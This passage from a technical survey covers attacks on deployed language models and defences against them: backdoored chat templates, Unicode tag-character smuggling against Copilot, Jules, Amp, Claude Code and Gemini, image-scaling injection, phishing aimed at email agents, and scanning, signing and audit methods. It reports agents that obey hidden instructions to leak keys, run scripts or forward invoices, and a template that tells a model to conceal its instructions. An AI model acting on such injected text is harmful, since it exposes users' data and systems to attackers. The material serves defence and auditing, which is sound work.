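Hugging Face ran each template in a sandbox and searched its text for suspicious strings. The search flagged about 70 models, and closer inspection cleared all but the known demonstration. This method can't find a backdoor that only adds instructions to the prompt. Some commercial scanners define an unsafe template just as narrowly. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* describes a check that treats a template as unsafe if it contains code that a sandbox would block.

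### Why 50 templates and 3,130 can both be right

Hodgkinson looked for hidden instructions. He removed duplicates and irrelevant differences, which reduced the metadata to about 1,200 distinct entries, and further comparison left roughly 50 templates for a person to read. He considered a template concerning if the copy inside the file differed significantly from the one in the repository's public metadata, especially if it added undisclosed instructions. The differences he found were stylistic or structural, or adapted the model to other software. He concluded that template poisoning was a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

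The 50 remained after this sorting, whereas the 3,130 are all the distinct templates that Fogel and colleagues counted. A count of distinct templates also depends on how strictly the software compares them. Two that differ by a single space are distinct if it compares exact text, but not if it ignores spacing. Fogel's earlier figure, from January 2026, was about 2,600, so either the number grew or the method changed.

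The file counts differ far more than the repository counts. Hodgkinson found about 219,000 files in 156,838 repositories, or 1.4 per repository, while Fogel and colleagues found about ten. Three months of growth can't explain the difference. Ten is plausible for repositories that hold a model in several compressed versions, so Hodgkinson's total probably leaves out many files. He reports analysing metadata from about 156,000 files, probably about one per repository.

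This matters because an attacker may alter only some of a repository's files. If an attacker alters one file in ten, a scan that reads one file at random has a 10% chance of picking an altered one.

Comparing the public template with the embedded one can also fail, because an attacker who creates a new repository controls both copies and can make them match. The added instruction would then be visible on the model's page, but a scan for mismatches wouldn't flag it.

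### A newer scan that did find backdoors

The c4nary tool analyses a template's structure without running it. It flags a template as dangerous if, for example, the template checks what the user wrote and, depending on the result, adds an instruction that didn't come from the conversation. Of the 192,032 repositories in the scan, 137,698 had a template to analyse and 52,378 had a readable file without one. The rest had no usable file or couldn't be read. Hodgkinson had reported that nearly all models have a template, so the two scans probably covered different sets of files.

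The tool flagged 28 repositories, about one in 4,900 of those with a template. In 24 of them, the template tries to run commands on the user's computer, which works only in software without a sandbox. The other four contain hidden instructions that depend on the conversation. The template in one of these, a modified Qwen model with "test" in its name, inserts a link and instructs the model not to mention the hidden instructions or why it chose the link.

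The developer judged from their names and contents that these were demonstrations, tests or research. An earlier summary of the project, *Canary*, reported 24 such templates, called them "malicious", and noted that some opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the computer. The change of label affects how many uploaders count as attackers, but loading such a file in unpatched software endangers the user whatever the uploader intended.

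These results weaken the claim that the hub has no templates with hidden instructions, but Hodgkinson may not have missed any, because the four templates may have appeared after January. The results still fit his broader conclusion, since none of the scans found a template evidently in use against real victims.

The developer reports no false alarms among the 28 flagged repositories, but this doesn't measure how many backdoors the tool missed. The tool read one representative file per repository, so it too could miss a tampered version next to a clean one. It also recognizes instructions partly by their wording, and the developer acknowledges that a paraphrase can get past any list of keywords. Suspicious conditions are also hard to tell from ordinary ones. The tool's milder warnings originally fired on 35% of templates, and the developer adjusted them until they fired on 0.29%. Such adjustments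 save reviewers work but may hide a real backdoor.

A classifier trained on many templates might recognize paraphrases that a keyword list misses. OWASP (2026) announced a free scanner from Fogel and a co-author in the programme of its November security conference. The scanner combines such a classifier with fixed rules. The announcement describes the training data as a hub-scale collection of templates but gives no results from scanning it.

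## Attacks and vendor responses in deployed products

Scans of model files can't detect attacks that arrive in emails and web pages. Evidence about these attacks comes from researchers who try them on real products and from companies that screen large volumes of email. The screening companies have better evidence on whether criminals use them. Most cases so far involve ASCII smuggling with Unicode tag characters.

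### Copilot and the coding agents

The researcher Riley Goodside made the technique public on 11 January 2024, according to Robust Intelligence (2024). That month Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported a way to use it against Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

Rehberger's attack put the invisible characters in the model's answer. The victim asked Copilot about an email or document from the attacker that contained an ordinary prompt injection. The injection made Copilot search the victim's other mail, encode what it found as tag characters, and attach them to a link. The link looked normal, but clicking it sent the invisible text to the attacker's server. Removing tag characters from incoming messages would not have stopped this, because the model wrote them. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August 2024, according to a news report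 cited in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*.

In 2025 Rehberger turned to coding agents, which can run commands as well as write text. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a test on Jules, a Google agent that takes its tasks from GitHub issues, the messages in which programmers report bugs and request changes. The issue's visible text contained a request for a one-line comment in the code. Its invisible text contained instructions to add a function, then compile and run the program. Jules drew up a plan, which its software approved automatically, and carried out every step. The hidden request appeared in the plan, so a user who read it all could have noticed. Rehberger adds that Gemini, the model behind Jules, doesn't always treat invisible text as instructions, but has done so much more often since version 2.5.

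Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, had the same weakness. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, a hidden instruction makes the agent find a secret access key on the programmer's computer and put it into a web address. When the agent opens the address, the site's owner receives the key. Rehberger put a short visible phrase before the hidden text because this made the attack more reliable. He used a similar phrase against Amazon's coding assistant in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. Such a phrase makes the attack easier to notice, since a careful reader may wonder why a bug report contains it.

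The newest of these demonstrations, from February 2026, uses a skill, which is a text file of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. People share skills much as they share software. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger took a skill about secure programming from OpenAI's own collection and added an invisible instruction to download and run a script. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the instruction. Rehberger had set the agent to run commands without asking; with the normal settings, it would have asked the user for permission first.

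The vendors' responses varied a great deal:

| Product | Rehberger's report | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Copilot | January 2024 | Fixed by August 2024 |
| Google's Gemini models | February 2024 | Accepted as a valid bug, not fixed by August 2025 |
| Google Jules | May 2025 | Not fixed by 15 August 2025 |
| Amp | June 2025 | Fixed quickly, apparently by cleaning the input |
| Claude Code, with a tampered skill | February 2026 | Detected the characters and refused by 10 February |

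Rehberger wasn't sure whether the change in Claude Code was deliberate. At about the same time, he found no such protection for skills in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

He also scanned OpenAI's skill collection and a public hub for skills, and found nothing that looked like a hidden instruction. Most of the invisible characters there came from emoji, and a few came from files for testing security scanners. His scanner raises a serious alarm only for more than ten tag characters in a row, so the Scottish flag emoji, which uses six, would not trigger one, and neither would a very short command.

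Since May 2025, GitHub, where many of these files are stored, has displayed a notice on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. GitHub (2025) advises users to open such a file in an editor that makes the characters visible. The notice helps human reviewers but doesn't protect an agent that reads the file directly. The announcement also mentions only files, and the attack on Jules three months later used an issue. As a broader remedy, one Language Log reader proposed that browsers and other programs show tag characters as gibberish instead of hiding them.

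### Google declines a fix

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, tested six assistants with tag characters. BeyondMachines reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude removed the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek processed them as text. An attacker could get them to Grok through posts on X, and to Gemini through the victim's email and calendar.

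In one test, the calendar showed an event called "Meeting", but Gemini's output to the user was "Meeting. It is optional." Markopoulos could also make Gemini give a false organizer and a false link. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation, because Gemini processed it as soon as it arrived.

FireTail reported the problem on 18 September, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, and Google answered that it would take no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reasons, which were that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

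This has some merit if the assistant only reads text to the user. Even if tag characters were removed, anyone who can send an invitation could still put a lie in it in ordinary visible text, and some people would believe it.

But a user, a colleague or a spam filter can catch a visible lie, whereas a suspicious user who opens the calendar sees nothing wrong when the text is hidden. The false details also come from the user's own assistant, which most people will trust more than an invitation from a stranger. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* also raises the possibility that an assistant with access to a mailbox could search it for the attacker, so the attack would no longer depend on fooling anyone. FireTail's calendar test didn't go that far, but Rehberger's work on Jules was comparable, because the agent ran the extra code by itself without anyone being deceived into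 running it.

Google's answer is also hard to reconcile with its decision in February 2024 to accept the same behaviour of its models as a valid bug. The fix would disrupt little, because almost no ordinary text needs tag characters. According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), the reply leaves responsibility with the user, who is the only person in the exchange unable to see the text.

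Google told SecurityWeek that defending against prompt injection was a "continued priority". It was responding to another researcher's demonstration, which used hidden text in an email, and said it had seen no sign of that method in real attacks.

It is unclear whether Google has since changed its position on tag characters, but its models' behavior had changed little by August 2026. In the classroom experiment by Aiersilan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash still followed requests written in tag characters without any hint.

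A later test, reported in FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), is weaker evidence because it used a different encoding. The company hid commands in variation selectors behind an emoji. Gemini detected the odd characters but couldn't decode them until the tester explained the encoding. It then followed the commands, and Grok did so on the second attempt. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not follow them.

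### Why the app and the programming interface differ

In FireTail's comparison, Claude removes tag characters, but Rehberger lists Claude among the models that decode them, and Graves got Claude Opus 4 to follow instructions written in them. These findings are compatible because a chat app's software can delete characters before passing a message to the model. Developers who use the programming interface, or API, bypass the app. If the company removes tag characters only in the app, developers' text reaches the model with those characters intact.

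The café's owner could therefore test a suspicious message in a vendor's chat app, see the assistant ignore the hidden part, and wrongly conclude that a website built on the same model is safe. For the same protection, the website's own software has to delete the hidden characters, as Sourcegraph apparently did with Amp.

A vendor can instead clean the text behind the API, which covers every application. Rehberger wrote in August 2025 that OpenAI seemed to be the only large vendor doing this. That would be consistent with GPT-5.2's near-zero scores with tag characters in Graves's experiments. But some customers need the exact text. A security company can't use a model to check a document for hidden messages if the API deletes them first.

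Text can enter even a single product by more than one route. FireTail found that Claude's app removed tag characters, but five months later Rehberger's tampered skill still worked in claude.ai. The most likely explanation is that the software cleaned typed messages but not skill files, though neither FireTail nor Rehberger tested this directly.

A filter for tag characters also lets other invisible characters through. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* presents an encoding that, like the zero-width code in Graves's tests, needs only two different invisible characters. Models are worse at reading such codes without help, and for now this limitation protects users more than the filters do.

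### Text that appears when an image shrinks

A similar attack works on images. Many AI products shrink large images before a model processes them, so the model receives a different image from the one the user uploaded. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated that an attacker can prepare an image in which readable text appears only after the product shrinks it.

The simplest way to shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height is to divide it into blocks of four by four pixels and keep one pixel from each. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can set them so that the small image shows a sentence, while the other fifteen sixteenths of the original still show, say, a photograph of a café. The same approach works against smoother methods, which calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones, but the attacker has to adjust more pixels,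 mainly those with the largest weights.

Trail of Bits used such an image against Google's command-line tool for Gemini. The image contained hidden instructions to send the user's calendar data to an outside address, and the model did so through a connected service. The tool was set to approve such actions without asking the user. The researchers also passed hidden text to the model in several other products, most of them Google's. The attack has to match the method a product uses to shrink images, which the researchers identified by sending test images.

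They advised limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product must shrink them, they recommended showing the user the version the model will receive, which is the same rule as for text filters.

### Tag characters in phishing email

In all of these cases the attacker was a researcher. The largest known use of tag characters by criminals was in phishing emails offering business loans, and it did not involve language models following instructions. Microsoft researchers found the emails when a rule they had written to detect hidden prompt injections began flagging them (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026, *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*).

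The senders inserted a single invisible character, the tag version of a space, into words such as "funding". The word looks normal to a reader, but a filter that searches for "funding" finds no match, and a classifier's tokenizer may split the word differently, as with the added letter in TokenBreak. The tag characters in the messages Microsoft examined did not encode a hidden sentence.

The first version of the rule flagged every email with a tag character. It kept flagging harmless messages, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji use tag characters. After Microsoft excluded the three flags, most of the remaining hits came from security software, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages. That left fairly few hits, so a real campaign would stand out.

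On 8 February 2026 the rule flagged about 21,000 messages, and the next day more than 1.3 million. Volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. It fell to almost nothing every weekend, which suggests scheduled bulk sending. By late March weekday volumes were about 80% lower, and the high-volume phase ended after 15 May. About 96% of the flagged messages came from finance-themed senders. They used hundreds of throwaway web domains, and Microsoft notes that the names of the twenty busiest on 9 February combined just 28 words, such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian".

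These numbers count attempts, and the trick seems to have helped few of them get through. According to Microsoft, other layers of its protection flagged over 99% of the messages without needing to detect the tag characters. For instance, they checked the reputation of senders and links, or read the text from an image of the message, where the split word appears whole. If the same share held on the busiest day, those layers missed fewer than 23,700 of 2.37 million messages, and the tag-character rule may have caught some of those. Microsoft sells this protection, and its figure covers only its own customers. A simple keyword filter at another business could have missed a much larger share.

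Microsoft didn't compare these messages with identical ones that lacked the tag characters, so its data doesn't show whether the trick helped. The closest evidence comes from ActiveCampaign, the legitimate marketing service through which the attackers sent most of their mail. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its content checks give the same result with and without invisible characters, and that they treat heavy use of them as suspicious. That result may still be wrong, since the service carried more than a million of these emails on many weekdays.

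Tag characters may even have hurt the senders, because they are so rare in ordinary mail that Microsoft could use them to identify the whole campaign. The security company Fortra had documented the same operation before the senders adopted tag characters, and the operation continued after they dropped them. Nobody outside the operation knows whether they dropped the characters because the technique had failed or for some unrelated reason.

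Microsoft mainly recommends removing or converting invisible characters before any filter checks the text and before an AI assistant reads the email.

### An invoice with a message for the email agent

On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign that used tag characters to give instructions to an AI agent. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarizes Sublime's post of 26 October. The visible part of the emails was ordinary invoice fraud. They went mainly to financial controllers and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. They contained an invoice for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity firm, a fake earlier conversation, and a 10% discount that was about to expire.

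The invisible text was an instruction to any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email, with the invoice attached, to what looked like the same company's accounts-payable address. This is a small, routine task, but an invoice that reaches the payments department from the controller's mailbox looks as if the controller has already dealt with it.

The attackers hid this instruction by writing it in tag characters and formatting that part of the email as tiny white text with no height or width. The tag characters conceal the wording from a filter that searches the email's code for suspicious phrases. They also make the attack easier to stop, because software that deletes tag characters removes the entire instruction but would leave tiny white text written in ordinary letters.

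Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some identified the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent doesn't name the models or give numbers, so readers can't calculate a rate. The attackers wanted the agent to forward the email, and none of the models did. But a model that repeats the instruction in a summary has clearly processed it, and might behave differently with permission to send mail.

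This target was new for Sublime. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) had written in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections the company saw in real email were meant to make AI security tools rate a malicious message as harmless. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda, another email security company, found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

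### How often such attacks succeed

Email security companies are well placed to count attempts, but they don't see the messages their filters miss, and they usually don't see what an agent does with a message that gets through. A researcher told IT Brew about phishing emails with hidden text meant to make an AI filter classify them as harmless. He had found a few dozen distinct cases in one week, but said of the tactic, "We did not see it work".

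These companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, which gives them a reason to publish striking cases. Even so, one of them, Darktrace, reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection as of May 2026 in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because a company whose agent forwarded a fraudulent invoice may find nothing in the visible email to explain why.

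## Which audits developers and hosts perform

A business that rents a closed model can't inspect the model's tokenizer, chat template or training data filters, so it has to rely on what the developer publishes about them. A business that downloads an open model can check most of these components itself, and can also use scans, signatures and tests from other organizations.

### What system cards report

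A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests with hostile input. In one, OpenAI had attacker models write a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether the model resists attacks other than those in its training data. In another test, the attacker reads each answer and adapts. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

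OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in production, so they measure only the model's own refusals. For prompt injections in outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 injections from its attack contests. It estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

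These are good results, but they are not audits of a component. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the attacks used forged role markers or invisible characters, or how often those attacks succeeded. An average of 99.79% is also compatible with complete failure against one kind of attack. It means that about one attack in 480 succeeds, so every attack with a forged tool marker could have worked if such attacks made up one in 500.

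OpenAI writes that it filtered its training data, partly to reduce personal information. It doesn't say there how much text the filters removed or how often they were wrong.

The table classifies how the card's sections on training data and robustness cover each component, and adds examples from other developers' publications. "Tested with results" means the developer reports an outcome for that component, and "mentioned" means the developer refers to the component but reports no outcome.

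| Component | GPT-6 Astra card, sections on training data and robustness | Examples from other developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokenizer | Not mentioned | Tested with results: Land and Bartolo worked at Cohere and included its models in their search for rarely trained tokens |
| Unicode handling | Not mentioned | Mentioned: Anthropic reports that government testers used character substitutions, but gives no rates |
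| Forged role markers | Not mentioned | Mentioned: Mistral AI explains why it moved its markers to reserved tokens |
| Prompt filters | Mentioned | Tested with results: Anthropic has published error rates and attack results for its filters |
| Training-data filters | Mentioned | Tested with results: Anthropic trained models with and without text about weapons |

OpenAI may still have run a test marked "not mentioned." A company may check its tokenizer before every release without thinking the results worth publishing, or may not disclose a weakness until it has a fix. But customers can't learn from these sections how the service treats a typed role marker.

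OpenAI combines the model's trained refusals with separate classifiers and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure measures the model's refusals, not how often the classifiers make mistakes.

Good results for one version do not always carry over to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these two models, released in November 2026, resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessors in some tests, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.

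Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the previous version, Fable 5, soon after its release, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Outsiders can hardly settle such a dispute unless the company has published what its filters should block and what it counts as a failure.

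In the earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports another general score, with Mythos 5 achieving the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The card also mentions weaknesses in child safety, which Anthropic largely addressed by changing the system prompt of its claude.ai app. That change doesn't apply to developers who use the API.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's evaluation approach and known limitations. This avoids repetition when nothing has changed, but if Google had changed a filter or the tokenizer between the two versions, the older card couldn't describe a test of that change.

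### What scanners on Hugging Face look for

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, for secrets such as passwords and access keys, and for dangerous pickle files. Pickle is a Python format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Hugging Face also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes four kinds of threat that the company's scanner began to detect after Protect AI started working with Hugging Face in October 2024. One is the "archive slip", in which a compressed archive contains a file name with steps such as "../". When the victim unpacks the archive, the file ends up outside the intended folder. MITRE's example of a program that checks a path too early involves the same trick.

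Palo Alto Networks, which bought Protect AI in 2025, checks chat templates only for code that a sandbox would block, so a clean scan is no evidence of what a template adds to the conversation. The tampered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded passed the hub's scans.

Checking the whole hub for hidden instructions would be practical. At the c4nary tool's current setting, its milder warnings would flag about 400 templates from its scan, which one person could read in a few days. At the original setting, they would have flagged about 48,000, too many for any hub to read by hand. The amount of reading therefore depends mostly on how many suspicious conditions the hub is willing to ignore.

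### What a signature on a model proves

A scanner checks files for known signs of danger, while a digital signature lets a user confirm that they are exactly the files a particular publisher released.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a way to sign whole models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format in June. People at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer wrote both documents.

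Signing relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. The procedure has four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path of each file next to its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
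3. The publisher signs the manifest and distributes the signature with the model.
4. The user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature belongs to the publisher the user expects.

Suppose the café's owner downloads a signed model, and someone has added one condition to its chat template on the way. With made-up hashes, the comparison looks like this:

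| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Tokenizer | b052… | b052… |
| Chat template | 39fa… | d8e4… |

Verification fails because of the third line. If the publisher is trustworthy, this check is better than any scanner because the owner doesn't need to know anything about templates or guess the trigger phrase. It would also catch an edited vocabulary. NVIDIA points out that the signature covers the manifest of all files rather than each file separately. An attacker therefore can't combine a template and a tokenizer that the publisher signed at different times.

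To check a signature, the user has to know whose it should be. Publishers can sign models with Sigstore, a free service in which they prove their identity by logging in to an account. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, the user then tells the software which identity to expect and which login service confirms it. The instructions in IBM's *Signature verification* give an IBM email address as the expected identity for Granite models. If a user copies the identity from a page that an attacker wrote, the attacker's own signature will pass.

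Adoption of model signing is still limited. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and HiddenLayer says that Google's Kaggle hub is also adopting the standard. IBM calls its signatures an experimental feature for security-conscious users.

Most of the GGUF files in earlier sections would gain little from a developer's signature. When a volunteer quantizes a model, the weights and their hashes change, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the new file, but this only proves who published it, and a stranger who adds a hidden instruction can sign the result too. The user still has to decide whether to trust the publisher or read the template.

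Signature checks can also miss extra files. IBM tells users to make sure, before they verify a model, that nobody has added, removed or changed files. But the signing software has an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The option is useful for folders that collect notes or temporary files, but it's risky for templates because Hugging Face's transformers library, for example, prefers a separate template file to the copy in the tokenizer's settings. If the publisher signed a model with the template in the settings, an attacker with access to the folder could add a separate template file, and the model would still pass verification with the option on.

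A signature also doesn't show what a remote server runs. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that signing covers stored model files but not the origin of the training data or the answers a server returns. Sharif proposes linking all of these in one chain of signed records. Anyone can submit such a draft. According to Sharif, no service in production yet signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a model version.

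### Tests of companies that host open models

Many people use large open models through a hosting company, which fills in the chat template, runs the tokenizer and extracts tool calls from the model's output. Two hosts running the same weights can give noticeably different answers if one of them gets any of these steps wrong.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that Kimi K2's performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. It published a test, which its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes as a way to choose a provider on more than price and speed. The test sends the host a fixed set of conversations in which the model may use tools. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it then compares the host's answers with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks the reason the model stopped, which shows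 whether it was trying to call a tool, and the content of the call.

The main measure is an F1 score for whether the host's model calls tools in the same cases as the official one. Suppose there are 100 conversations. The official service calls a tool in 40 of them and the host in 38, and they agree on 36. Then:

F1 = 2 × 36 / (40 + 38) ≈ 0.92

A second measure is the share of tool calls whose arguments fit the format the tool requires. If 35 of the host's 38 calls have valid arguments, the score is about 92%. An agent that needs to make ten calls in a row, each with a 92% chance of being valid, finishes without an invalid call only about 43% of the time.

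Moonshot AI has since added tests for other parts of the system. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* includes a benchmark with varied images, to check how the host prepares them for the model, and long mathematical answers, to reveal errors from compressed weights or faulty memory management that do not appear in short ones. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models so that they can find problems before their customers do, and plans to publish a ranking of the results.

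The failures these tests find come from the chat template surprisingly often. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a programmer ran Moonshot's test on the vLLM server to see whether it could match the official service's near-perfect results. The article's main advice is to use copies of Kimi K2 with the corrected chat template. Anyone who downloaded the model before the correction and never updated the template may still have the problem.

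OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a collection of guides, includes one on verifying that a host has implemented the open-weight gpt-oss models correctly. The test doesn't need a data centre, since Willison (2025) tried it on a laptop with LM Studio.

The gpt-oss models use a new conversation format called Harmony. Fireworks AI, which hosts the models, reports that it fixed an error in the Harmony tokenizer and shared the correction. It then repeated the tool-calling benchmarks, scored higher than OpenAI had, and concluded that OpenAI had under-reported its scores by 5–10%. Fireworks sells access to these models and concedes that differences in the test setup could also explain the gap. Still, a formatting error is a plausible cause, and OpenAI's test setups can contain mistakes too. In September 2026 it revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions because of what the system card calls a misconfiguration.

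A conformance test also needs a correct reference. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of gpt-oss-120b lists differences between the template in OpenAI's repository and OpenAI's published description of the format, mostly in how the model calls tools. A host that copied the template and a host that followed the description would send the model different prompts, and each could claim to follow OpenAI's recommendations.

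None of these tests is designed to detect attacks. They use ordinary conversations, so a host that turns every typed role marker into a reserved id can score perfectly, particularly if the developer's own service does the same. A tampered template would also pass unless one of the conversations happened to contain its trigger. The tests would probably catch some edited vocabularies, however. In Divyanshu's demonstration, one altered token added an unwanted call to every list of tool calls, which a comparison with the official answers should reveal.

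Extending these audits would take little work. Most services report the number of input tokens because they charge by it, so an outsider can learn how a host treats role markers without seeing any token ids. For example, Qwen3's start-of-turn marker can be encoded as one reserved token or six ordinary ones. A tester could send a message with ten copies of the marker, separated by ordinary words, and then the same message without the markers. If the counts differ by about 10, the host is producing reserved ids. A difference of about 60 means it encodes the markers as ordinary text, and no difference suggests it deletes them.

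### What rules and guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including how they cleaned and filtered the training data. Developers have to give this documentation to regulators on request but only have to publish a summary of the training content, so regulators may learn things about a company's filters that its customers can't.

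Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists filtering training data and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as examples of safeguards. The chapter calls for safeguards that withstand attacks and lets developers choose how to test them. Neither this list nor the Act's passage on data filtering mentions tokenizers or chat templates.

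Security guidance describes the attacks in more detail. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications includes attacks that split an instruction into pieces or encode it in Base64 or emoji. It recommends input filters, clear separation of outside content, and regular attack tests. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning cover similar topics.

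This guidance helps identify which risks to worry about, but it doesn't define a passing result. An operator could follow OWASP's advice to run attack tests, use only plain-language injections, score well, and never learn that the tokenizer accepts typed tool markers.

### A minimum audit

Published experiments already contain nearly everything that a basic audit needs. The table lists one test for each component and who performs it now.

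| Component | Minimum test | Who already performs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible characters | Hide a harmless instruction in each family of characters and send it by every route into the product | Outside researchers, on selected products |
| Prompt filter | Send harmful and harmless requests, plain and altered | Anthropic and government testers, at least in part |
| Role markers | Put every marker in a message and check for reserved ids | Researchers, on popular public tokenizers |
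| Chat template | Compare it with the original and read every condition that depends on the user's text | Hugging Face and its partners, for code; independent scans, for hidden instructions |
| Vocabulary | Compare every id and its string with the original | Possible through signatures for NVIDIA's catalogue and IBM's Granite models |
| Rarely trained tokens | Ask the model to repeat the most suspicious tokens | Researchers, on open models |
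| Hosting | Run the developer's conformance test after every update | Moonshot and some users and hosts |
| Training-data filter | Measure what it misses and what it wrongly removes | Some developers and researchers, in experiments |

To test how a system handles invisible characters, the tester can hide "Reply VIOLET" behind an ordinary question, once in tag characters, once in zero-width characters and once in variation selectors. The tester should try every route by which text reaches the model, because claude.ai appears to have cleaned typed messages but not skill files. If the operator's log shows that the software deletes the characters, one trial per route is enough. If the characters reach the model and the operator relies on the model to ignore them, the tester needs many more trials. A model that ignores the hidden text in six out of six trials could still follow it up to 39% of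 the time, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. The test should also include a Persian word with a non-joiner, a family emoji and the Scottish flag, to check that the cleaning leaves them intact.

The prompt filter test needs the harmless requests as a control, as in the homoglyph experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The tester should send each altered request to both the filter and the model. Measuring the two success rates separately and multiplying them can greatly overstate the risk, because the requests garbled enough to pass the filter may be the same ones that the model can't read.

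Checking role markers is easier, because a tokenizer always gives the same result for the same text. The tester takes the list of added tokens from the tokenizer's file, including tool markers not labeled "special", and encodes each one inside a message using the production software. The message should produce no reserved ids. For a hosted model, counting input tokens is the next best method.

An operator can check a chat template by reading any differences between the two versions, using the exact file that will run. The operator can also fill in both versions with the same set of conversations and compare the resulting prompts, but this will miss any condition that those conversations don't trigger. Comparing vocabularies is purely mechanical, and a computer can check all of the about 128,000 entries in Llama 3's vocabulary in seconds.

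A search for rarely trained tokens makes sense whenever a developer builds a new tokenizer, reuses an old one with different training data, or transplants tokens from another model. After a transplant, the developer should also run the before-and-after comparison on ordinary prompts, which should catch most of the planted tokens that the search misses.

The training-data filter is the one component that only the developer can audit properly, and random samples of the filtered text are not enough. In the earlier example of a blocklist followed by a classifier, 69 harmful documents remained among about 990,000. A reviewer would have to read about 43,000 documents to expect to find three of them. A more practical test is to mix 1,000 known documents on the unwanted subject into the text before filtering and count how many get through. If 20 do, the filter catches about 98%. The added documents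 should be real web pages, because Anthropic's experience suggests that documents written by a model are a poor substitute. The developer has to remove any that get through before training.

Wrongly removed text is easier to measure because the developer only has to check the documents the filter removed. A random sample of 400 of them gives the share that are harmless to within about five percentage points. The developer can also run the filter on equal samples from different dialects and compare the removal rates, much as Dodge and colleagues did for C4 after Google had released it.
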